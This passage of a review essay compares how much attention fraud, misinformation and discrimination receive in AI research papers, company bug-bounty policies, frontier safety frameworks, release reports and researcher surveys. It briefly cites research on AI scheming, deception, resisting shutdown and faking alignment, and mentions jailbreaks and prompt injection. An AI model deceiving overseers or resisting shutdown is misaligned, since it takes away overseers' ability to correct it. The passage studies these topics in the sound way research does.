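There is a strong case for counting ethics papers as AI risk research. A good paper on biased hiring tools helps rejected applicants as much if it appears at an ethics conference as it would elsewhere. Rao and colleagues published their study at one of the three ethics conferences in this count, so excluding those conferences would also exclude the paper that started the argument. The narrower definition still makes sense if the complaint is only that companies and governments that listen mainly to safety researchers will hear little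 about discrimination.

The result also depends on how safety is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes robustness and explanation for all kinds of AI system. Silva and Oduro found that, among papers that appear in both studies, their own model had classed 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics but only 27% of the safety papers as safety. Under the wider definition, pure ethics papers make up 46% of the combined literature instead of 66%. If fairness were still about 42% of ethics, it would be 19% of the total, and the ratio would fall to 0.7, or to almost exactly 1 with toxic content left out of the incidents. This is a rough estimate from two different sets of conferences, but a change in definition could plainly account for a shortfall or surplus of this size.

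### What the papers contain

The number of papers on a topic is weak evidence of whether the research would help anyone. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figure hardly changed as the field grew. It varies by subject, from 2% for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to 22% for red-teaming and 46% for auditing, which had only 13 papers.

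The 11% reflects how researchers describe their work more than what the work is useful for. Phrases such as "harmful content" did not count, nor did mentions of catastrophic risk alone. A paper on a method that stops a chatbot from writing scam messages would not count if it described the method only as reducing harmful outputs.

Hardly any of the other 89% of safety papers are directly about catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on keeping control of an untrustworthy system and one on biological risk. Those 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety total. Papers on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72%, and all three kinds of work could in principle help against both ordinary and extreme harms.

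The figure of 28 is low partly because the study leaves out workshops, preprints (papers released before peer review) and companies' own reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, included preprints from 35 research organisations and other sources. In a smaller collection, they labelled 34 papers as about AI agents that resist shutdown, 37 as about AI that improves itself, and 33 as about models that only pretend to share their trainers' goals. A paper could have up to three labels, so these counts may overlap. Conference counts alone are weak evidence against the view that safety researchers care most about catastrophe, but they do count against the simpler idea that conference papers on extreme risks have replaced papers on bias.

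Many papers study discrimination, but few do the most useful work, which is to examine real systems. Audits of such systems have uncovered some of the clearest cases, such as the hospital software that underestimated how ill Black patients were. Yet just 4.9% of ethics papers use an audit and 4.8% draw on evidence from a system in use, while 68.5% rely on automated measurements. Among safety papers, 0.4% use an audit and 0.8% draw on evidence from a system in use. In the fairness literature, 883 papers are about the fair allocation of things such as loans and jobs, but only 67 ethics papers are mainly about audits for bias or other algorithmic faults.

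So a researcher could accept that discrimination gets its full share of papers and still want a different mix. Another proof about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy won't show whether a particular lender is turning people down because of their race. (The hospital study itself appeared in the journal *Science*, so a count of conference papers leaves it out, and the real number of audits must be higher.)

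### Two fields that seldom meet

Some researchers attribute the uneven attention to a split between AI safety and AI ethics. They say the two groups attend different conferences, work with different colleagues and accept different kinds of evidence, so each knows little about the harms the other studies. A safety researcher listing AI risks might therefore write fifteen lines about system failures and only one about bias.

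Safety and ethics researchers are split, though less deeply than the headline numbers suggest. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers and authors by counting keywords from two lists, then mapped who had co-written papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

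They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two fields, and concluded that contact between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%. A few prolific people connect most co-authorship networks, whatever the subject.

A table in the paper's appendix shows a weaker separation between safety and ethics researchers. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9% of mixed pairs. An ethics researcher is therefore slightly easier to reach from a safety researcher than from another ethics researcher. If the labels were assigned at random, the expected figure for mixed pairs would be 21.5%, so the two groups are somewhat separated, but far from completely. Just over half of the authors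 in the network had used keywords from both lists.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the contents of 1,775 papers from the two largest ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. Each paper got one score for how far it engaged with the other field and another for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Both scores were low in 95.4% of the papers. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

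The researchers call this lack of overlap "disengagement" and describe it as a refusal to engage, but the scores can't establish that. Somebody who writes about fairer credit scoring may have no reason to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The scores are also less reliable than their final kappas of 0.68 and 0.62 suggest. The researchers' first check gave 0.48 and 0.38, and the figures rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. But 95% of papers fall in one group, so the basic finding that few papers deal with both fields still holds.

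This separation can do practical harm. Silva and Oduro list papers showing that toxic-language filters and some kinds of alignment training work badly for racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. People build these tools to make AI safer, but the researchers who documented the harm presented it as an ethics problem. Several of them published at language conferences that also take safety papers, so the people who needed the work could at least have found it there.

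The split between the two fields explains why someone who reads only safety papers would think discrimination is neglected. It explains less about the gap that Rao and colleagues measured, because the MIT repository contains frameworks from both fields, and 63% of the frameworks in its March 2025 edition mention unfair discrimination. Different funding sources and beliefs about catastrophe may separate the fields as much as their choice of conferences does.

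The split between the two fields is least convincing as an explanation for the lack of research on fraud, because neither field studies fraud much. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* gave every paper it counted up to three risk labels. The label for bias in automated decisions went to 843 papers, the label for impersonation and fake identities to 12, and the label for political misinformation and fake news to 8. A broader label for damage to civic debate and social justice went to 127. The safety side's list of risks added 6 papers on malicious deepfakes and 40 on cyberattacks. None of the 116 labels was for fraud or scams. One of the paper's two researchers assigned the labels and nobody checked them independently, but the gap between 843 and 12 is too large to depend on precise labelling.

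Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separate agendas let issues "fall through the cracks" between the two fields. Fraud could be one of these issues, since people who worry about catastrophe may find it too ordinary and people who study unjust institutions may find it too plainly criminal. It is also possible that people outside both fields study it.

### Where research on fraud might be

Computer security researchers and criminologists were studying fraud before chatbots existed, and political scientists and communication scholars were studying propaganda. None of the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's count specialises in these fields, or in computer vision, where researchers publish much of the work on detecting deepfakes.

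Roytburg and Miller included one conference on secure machine learning, but their filter would have removed a lot of other relevant work. They told the language model to reject papers about traditional cybersecurity threats and papers that only apply AI to another field's problem. The second rule would probably exclude a paper on using AI to spot scam messages. These rules are reasonable for a study of the safety and ethics communities, but they mean the study isn't evidence that fraud is neglected.

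Some work falls outside these counts. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) presents a tool that simulates what a scammer is likely to write next and explains to a potential victim why a conversation looks suspicious. It is aimed at researchers in human-computer interaction, a field that also has no specialist conference among the ten. This kind of protective research would help fraud victims most, and a count of safety and ethics papers could easily miss it.

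According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), criminology's connection with AI goes back to the 1980s, and the field's publications that use machine learning have multiplied in the past five years. Most of that growth is in using AI to study crime, so it doesn't show that research on crimes committed with AI has grown similarly. Criminologists who write about such crimes mostly treat AI as a tool that human offenders use. That approach fits fraud far better than the safety literature's interest in systems with goals of their own.

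People who work on the subject don't describe it as well covered, however. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested how much help language models give over a whole conversation with someone planning a romance scam, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive. The models gave only limited practical help when the testers used no advanced tricks to get round their safeguards. The study covers those crimes because they are common and costly, yet Mai writes that systematic evidence on how AI might facilitate them is lacking. A specialist introducing a new study has some reason to stress how little research exists, but Mai works in the field where that research would be found.

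OpenAlex covers every subject, so Strauss and colleagues' search would have picked up a paper by a criminologist at New York University or a communication scholar at Stanford if its abstract mentioned language models and phishing. They found only 61 papers under misinformation, phishing and spam, about 1.2% of the adjusted total. This makes a large hidden literature at those eleven institutions somewhat less likely, at least up to March 2025. But they didn't search for scams or fraud by name, and most criminologists work elsewhere, so such a literature could still exist.

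The counts may well miss a substantial amount of research on disinformation, because scholars of communication and politics have studied propaganda for generations and many now study AI. How much fraud research they miss is harder to guess. A useful count would search security, criminology and banking journals for work on scams, impersonation and voice cloning. Without one, nobody can calculate a coverage ratio for papers on fraud, and the best numerical evidence that fraud is neglected is still its small number of entries in risk frameworks.

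## What AI companies test, document and accept reports about

Research papers are a small part of what AI companies do about fraud, false answers and bias. Companies also invite outsiders to report flaws, set rules for when a model is too dangerous to release, and test models before selling them. Their rules and reporting policies mostly prioritize cyberattacks, weapons and stolen data over the harms most common in incident databases. These documents are better evidence of what companies promise and publish than of what their staff work on.

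### Which flaws companies want to hear about

Many software companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay rewards, known as bug bounties. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from lists by the market analyst Gartner. Ninety-six (36%) had no public channel for reports, not even an email address, and 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies.

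The 36% figure for companies with no reporting channel is weak evidence about any particular harm, because a company with no address for security reports won't receive reports of stolen passwords either. Many of these companies are probably young and haven't set up security processes yet. Of the companies that make the underlying models, only 8% had no channel.

In the policies that mention AI, Piao and colleagues found 140 references to specific problems and recorded whether the company accepted or excluded reports about each one.

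| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

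The study's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but the counts support 14%. These percentages are based on only a few mentions, so the hallucination figure would have doubled if one more of the seven policies had accepted reports of hallucinations. The row for harmful output is also hard to interpret because it combines abusive content with insecure output, which is closer to an ordinary security flaw. Across all 264 companies, 5% accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation.

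For comparison, Piao and colleagues examined 320 incidents from the AIID that involved 47 of the companies. Discrimination and toxicity made up 26% of them and misinformation 15%, for a total of 41%. Elsewhere in the study, they put toxic content and false information alone at 47%, which is inconsistent with the other figures because both belong to the domains that make up the 41%. By either figure, these incidents are very common, but few companies say they want reports about them.

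Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 359 papers from four computer security conferences. More than half of the papers were about technical attacks on models, such as poisoning training data or altering inputs to cause errors. This adds little to the evidence about research, because security conferences publish security papers. They acknowledge that they would have found different subjects at other AI conferences.

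### Can a company fix a false answer?

Companies give several reasons for excluding these problems. OpenAI calls them "not standalone vulnerabilities" in its policy and says that solving them usually takes substantial research. Seven companies regard the output as expected behaviour, and eight want proof of a security impact. Meta says the problems can't be reproduced consistently. Google says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible.

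This is a convincing argument against paying a bounty for every false answer. Fixing a security hole in a database protects everyone who uses it, but correcting one invented court case doesn't stop the model from producing others. Anyone can find a false answer in an afternoon, so the company would pay for thousands of reports of a problem it already knew about.

The chance that a report won't lead to a patch is a poor reason to refuse it. A company could use a hundred reports of wrong doses for the same medicine to decide where to test, even if none of them led to a patch. Google's point about sessions also fails for fraud, because when a scammer jailbreaks a chatbot, the person who loses money may never have used it.

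Discrimination is harder to report because showing it usually takes many matched tests, more than most bug hunters submit. But some companies ask for evidence of bias. The travel company Skyscanner gives testers an example query for bias testing, and in 2024 some companies set bounties for specific problems such as bias or misuse of generated content. Anthropic has extended its bounty programme to jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards broadly, which gives its engineers a method to block rather than a single bad answer.

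Companies can exclude a problem from a bug bounty and still accept reports about it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, send people with complaints about AI to a separate form or address, without a reward. The study's title quotes a line about abuse risks that Google used to explain why it has a dedicated channel for them. Piao and colleagues recommend separate safety reporting, monitoring of trends, and enough data sharing for outsiders to study the harm. They don't argue that bug bounties should cover content. They couldn't see companies' internal testing, so the study shows what companies ask outsiders to report but little about what staff look for.

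### Which risks can hold up a release

AI companies make their strongest commitments in frontier safety frameworks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines as policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Most of these frameworks use thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and promises to add stronger safeguards or withhold release if a model has it.

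The evaluation organisation METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows how many of them cover each risk, based on METR's list.

| Risk | Frameworks that cover it |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 8 |
| Large-scale manipulation | 2 (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA) |
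| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (Cohere, NVIDIA) |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 (Cohere) |
| Fraud, by name | 0 |

A risk's place on this list can commit a company to expensive safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The model therefore needed stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. The same framework would not have required any action if OpenAI had found that Astra favoured some job applicants by race.

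Part of the reason is how companies define a severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. People reported a total of less than $1 billion in AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025, spread over thousands of complaints. Fraud could become several times more common without any single incident reaching that size, and a biased hiring tool might never kill anyone or destroy any property.

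Companies can reasonably answer that these frameworks exist for disasters too severe to handle by trial and error, and that ordinary usage rules and laws deal with the rest. But Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks also influence which tests companies build, and that those tests then affect which work researchers can get funded and published. If so, leaving discrimination out of the frameworks would reduce research on it even at companies that take it seriously. Silva and Oduro don't measure this effect, and companies may instead be writing thresholds for the abilities that researchers have already learned to test.

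OpenAI has removed manipulation from its frameworks and partly restored it. An early version of its Preparedness Framework had a threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

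OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and argued that OpenAI still had to do its part, even though a wider response from society was also needed.

A year later, the *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation as one of four main risks. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for AI, so regulation probably brought the category back, though it hasn't yet led to a test for it. The framework sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The company says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence operations,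 whose success seems to depend mainly on finding an audience.

### The two frameworks that name discrimination

NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks name discrimination, but their commitments are weaker than a short summary suggests. Silva and Oduro write that in NVIDIA's framework, unlawful discrimination at scale "escalates to mandatory review" by an independent ethics committee. In the framework itself, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the review depends on a model's intended use, its capabilities and how independently it operates. A frontier model would need a committee's approval whether or not anybody had found bias in it. The document lists discrimination among the hazards such models may present, but it sets no level of bias that would block a release. NVIDIA also stated that it wasn't developing frontier models at the time.

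NVIDIA gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The formula has no separate term for the number of people harmed. It also gives lower scores to gradual harms. A permanent harm that begins instantly gets 4 points for severity (2 for duration and 2 for speed), while a permanent harm that builds up slowly gets 2.5. Discrimination would often score lower for this reason, though it could regain some points for being hard to detect.

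Even so, NVIDIA is unusual in connecting its risk assessment to real harm. Simkin and colleagues say the company's list of hazards draws on incident records, including the AIID and the OECD's monitor.

Cohere (2025) goes further in one respect, because its framework covers harmful output from ordinary, well-meant use as well as malicious use. Its first example is a tool that summarises résumés for hiring managers, where it rates both the likelihood and the severity of discrimination as high. It rates child sexual abuse material and malware as at least as severe, but unlikely among the businesses that buy its models. These ratings are illustrative judgements, and Cohere bases the high likelihood of discrimination on the amount of research on the subject rather than a count of cases.

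When Cohere (2025) announced the framework, it said it was "not focused on speculative risks". Its priorities also make commercial sense, since an employer that buys its software may have a legal duty not to discriminate. But METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release in Cohere's framework or NVIDIA's. So the two companies that name discrimination have not made the kind of promise about it that others make about weapons.

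### What companies report when they release a model

Companies also test for harms that their frameworks leave out, so the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on "Current Harms" separately from their safety frameworks. The most detailed audit of such testing, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined developers' release reports for 186 models, along with 248 sources published after release, mostly studies and rankings by outsiders.

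The team looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A subject got 0 if the report contained no evaluation of it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results without enough explanation, and 3 for results that a reader could properly interpret. The developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

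Some of that difference comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so nearly every study they found contained an evaluation. They scored developers on all seven subjects, including those the developers never mentioned. The 2.64 is therefore evidence that outsiders explain their evaluations well, but not that they evaluate most models.

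The trend in developers' reports is more useful. The next table combines the study's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Reporting on bias has declined the most. The mix of companies changes from year to year, which could explain some of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent release in the study. The figures are erratic, though. In the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias, based on 11 models, jumped to 1.09, its highest since early 2023.

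Cohere's reports are consistent with its framework. The company averaged 1.83 for bias and 2.0 for unequal performance, the second-highest score in each category among the 16 developers in the study's main comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored between 1.2 and 1.5 for bias, and Mistral scored 0.27.

The audit doesn't show how companies treat all three harms, because it has no category for fraud or false answers. Reuel and colleagues scored only what developers published, and they left out reports that companies produced with outside testers such as METR because those reports covered other subjects, like biological weapons.

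### The price of bad news

Strauss and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the lack of research on AI in use. A company that showed that its chatbot misled patients could lose customers, draw scrutiny from regulators and supply evidence for a lawsuit. They point out that AI companies already face lawsuits. Families have sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 lawsuits accuse AI developers of copyright infringement.

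They also give examples of companies loosening their rules despite evidence of harm. Meta allowed explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after the claims against Character.AI, and OpenAI dropped its image generator's restrictions on depicting real people. These examples suggest that companies will accept some risk of harm to make a product more attractive, but they don't show that anyone stopped a study.

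Reuel and colleagues have more direct evidence from interviews with ten people at organisations that develop models. One person at a for-profit company said evaluations often run only if they help people adopt a product, affect business metrics, or "if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common this is, but the admission is more believable because it is against the company's interest.

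Concern for reputation can also encourage testing. Another interviewee said that companies concentrate on toxic output because they see it as a corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to their reputations. A chatbot's racist reply can spread online within an hour, but a slightly lower pass rate for one group isn't visible to any single customer. This would explain why sensitive content gets the most consistent coverage in release reports while coverage of bias has declined. It is also consistent with Cohere's case, since its customers could be sued over a biased hiring tool.

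The commercial explanation is weaker for fraud. People mostly blame scams on the scammer, and a company that catches scammers looks conscientious. Strauss and colleagues themselves complain that companies' occasional disclosures deal almost entirely with malicious use and overlook equally harmful but profitable uses. This suggests that commercial motives should lead companies to publish more about fraud than about the faults of their own products. A company might still prefer not to count the scams it failed to stop.

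### Who has the data

Strauss and colleagues add that outsiders lack the data to do this research. Only the companies have the records of users' prompts and the models' replies, the internal reports of safety incidents, and the results of most internal tests. Academics who get access often face tight limits and a requirement that the company approve publication. Strauss and colleagues contrast this with medicines, cars and aircraft, where independent testing and compulsory disclosure are normal.

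Lack of data explains some gaps better than others. Researchers can test a chatbot for bias or false answers without anyone's records, but they can't see how often scammers use it or what happened to the people who believed its answers. So lack of data could explain why academics write little about AI fraud, but not why companies publish little on subjects where they have the data.

The developer doesn't always have the data either, particularly when customers run its models on their own computers. With a hiring tool, the employer has the records of who applied and who got an interview. Strauss and colleagues mention a similar gap at Anthropic, whose tool for studying conversations covered people using its app but not businesses that build products on its models. Giving researchers access to developers' records would therefore help more with fraud through a public chatbot than with discrimination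 by an employer.

Strauss and colleagues propose structured access, in which approved researchers study usage records through a controlled system. They expect this to require a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that cooperate, because the records could help someone sue them.

### Work that companies don't publish

Much of AI companies' work on misuse never becomes a research paper, which is a good reply to the charge that they neglect it. They employ people to find and ban abusive accounts, and they describe some of the results in threat reports. OpenAI's framework mentions automated detection, human review, investigations and an incident response plan. A newer statement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also covers protection against misuse after release and the disclosure of incidents.

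Companies also have a strong security reason to withhold the details of how they detect fraud. A scammer who knew which phrases or payment patterns led to a ban would avoid them. This is a reasonable explanation for a shortage of papers on the subject.

Security is a weak reason for silence about discrimination, because publishing a résumé tool's pass rates for different groups would not help criminals. If security were the main reason for silence, companies would keep quiet about fraud and publish freely about bias. Instead, they publish accounts of the criminals they catch, while their reporting on bias has declined, as we would expect if they mainly feared blame. The evidence therefore favours fear of blame as the explanation for their silence about discrimination, though poor tests could also be responsible. One of Reuel's interviewees said that bias depends so much on context that no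 evaluations exist for it, although Meta and others had published some in earlier years.

An auditor with access to all the tests a company had run could distinguish between these explanations by comparing them with the published ones. If the unpublished results were mostly unfavourable, that would suggest concealment. If they were similar to the published ones, the company had probably just not bothered to write them up. If the company had run hardly any tests, that would show neglect, whatever the reason. Court cases that force companies to hand over internal documents could reveal some of the same information.

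If companies began to publish on bias once a safe harbour kept the results from being used against them in court, that would show that fear of liability had been holding them back. If nothing changed, the cause would more likely be a lack of staff, good methods or interest.

For fraud, the most useful evidence would be figures that reveal little about how a company detects it. The company could report each month how many accounts it had banned for scams, how long they had been active, and how many it had found before a victim complained.

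## What surveys and funding records show about researchers' priorities

Researchers may write little about fraud, misinformation and discrimination because they worry more about other risks, such as AI systems that escape human control. This explains the shortage of papers on fraud better than the shortage on misinformation. Hardly any researcher names fraud as a worry, but false information came near the top in each of several surveys, so lack of concern can't be the whole reason why so few papers deal with it.

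### Conference authors in 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Because of the survey's age, the answers are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded, a rate of 15%. Each respondent could claim a $50 reward.

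About half of the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of that group, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes, and 79% did for AI that manipulates public opinion on a large scale. AI bias that makes unjust situations worse, as when a hiring system learns to discriminate by race or gender, ranked sixth by the share who felt extreme concern, one place above a powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong.

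The respondents did take catastrophe seriously. Grace and colleagues used three wordings to ask about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Someone can give such an estimate and still think deepfakes deserve more concern over the next thirty years.

The ratings don't show whether people thought a scenario especially likely or especially bad. The sample also left out the main AI ethics conferences, as Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Including them would presumably have moved bias up the list. Mitchell also suspected, correctly, that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author,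 but AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to people's views on extremely bad outcomes.

Answers to another set of questions show that researchers can consider a problem important without prioritizing work on it. Respondents read a summary of the central worry of AI safety, that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Over half (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Researchers could presumably also be concerned about misinformation without prioritizing work on it.

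Most respondents (70%) also wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more. Half of them had seen a definition of that research with an extra example about finding and reducing bias in AI models, and Grace and colleagues found that it made no difference to the answers. There was therefore no sign that these researchers valued safety research less when it included bias, although one example in a list of five is easy to skim over.

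### An open question in 2024

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised surveys that ask researchers for probabilities of disaster, and asked an open question instead. They sent invitations from University College London to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey. The 4,260 responses analysed are 4.3% of the number invited.

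In total, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand and gave each up to three labels. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias was eighth with 4.5%, and existential risk had 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that last figure, perhaps too much. They labelled another 4.0% of answers as about alignment and control, and 2.0% as about superintelligent or sentient systems. The count also leaves out anyone whose second-greatest fear is extinction. But even if no answer had more than one of these three labels, the total would be 9.4%, still less than the share for malicious use.

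Only 0.9% of answers, from roughly 33 people, were labeled as fraud. Some answers labeled as malicious use must also have been about scammers, since that label covers harm by criminals. Still, few researchers mentioned scams, even though they could name anything. They answered in mid-2024, before fraud came to dominate the incident databases, so a new survey might find more mentions of it.

The result for bias also depends on who answered. About 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men, and 81% of respondents were men. Over nine in ten people ignored the survey email, so any difference between them and those who answered could seriously skew the results.

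The survey also gave researchers a fixed list of possible harms. Their three most common choices were disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that the British public had chosen in an earlier poll. *AI's Promise and Peril*, Santa Cruz Works' summary of a *Nature* article, reports that 77% of researchers said AI makes misinformation worse.

### Specialists in AI risk

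*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The team, which includes creators of the MIT repository, recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. Most people who publish on AI don't write risk frameworks, but these specialists are closer to those who do. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

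For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that in a year. Small losses could therefore add up to a severe harm on this scale.

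The experts rated five risks highest and almost equally severe, on the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, followed by concentrated power at 3.47 and false or misleading information at 3.44. As in the MIT taxonomy, false information here meant only inadvertent falsehoods. The experts gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophe, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, so its high score comes more from serious harm short of catastrophe.

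The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first at 26.8%. Disinformation and influence had 22.1%, and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which belongs to the misinformation domain, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Neither fraud nor discrimination was in the top five for severity or concern.

These ratings probably run high. Experts could nominate themselves, and they rated severity only for their own subjects, which people tend to consider important. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which risks deserve more research, or which ones anyone could reduce. An expert might rate false information as severe and still think more papers on it would be a waste of time.

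The table puts the three surveys side by side. The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Worry | Grace and colleagues, 2023: substantial or extreme concern | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024: main worry | Saeri and colleagues, 2025: among top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% | 21.6% (loss of shared reality) |
| Manipulation of opinion | 79% | 1.9% | 22.1% (disinformation and influence) |
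| Discrimination | Sixth of 11 by extreme concern | 4.5% | Outside the top five |
| Advanced AI that causes catastrophe | Seventh of 11 by extreme concern | 3.4% (existential risk) | 21.6% (dangerous capabilities) |
| Fraud | Not on the list | 0.9% | Outside the top five |

### Concern without papers

Concern about a topic does not determine how much researchers study it. False information raises more concern than bias, but Silva and Oduro found over nine times as many papers on fairness as on misinformation.

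Some of this mismatch comes from the word "misinformation". Grace and colleagues gave deepfakes as their example of it, and O'Donovan and colleagues used an answer about fake videos that influence voters. Both would usually count as disinformation in the MIT taxonomy, and risk frameworks cover disinformation fairly well. But Silva and Oduro's category, "misinformation and public discourse", ought to include papers on deliberate fakes, so the choice of word would not explain the shortage of papers there.

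One possible reason is that researchers see these harms as somebody else's responsibility. Nearly a quarter of the answers in the London survey were about how people use AI, under labels such as malicious use, misuse and uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. A machine learning researcher who thinks this way could worry about propaganda but work on something else. However, two thirds of the respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world effects, so most don't place all the responsibility on users.

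A majority of respondents also agreed that the technology industry has too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. If they are right, researchers' own worries matter less than those of whoever pays for the computers and salaries. Researchers may also have the skills to study a biased dataset but not the effect of a false story on its readers. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

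Fraud ranks low in concern and also receives little research coverage. This doesn't show that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about fraud, because most of the worries that ranked above fraud in the London survey, such as jobs, hype and privacy, are unrelated to catastrophe.

### People who expect catastrophe

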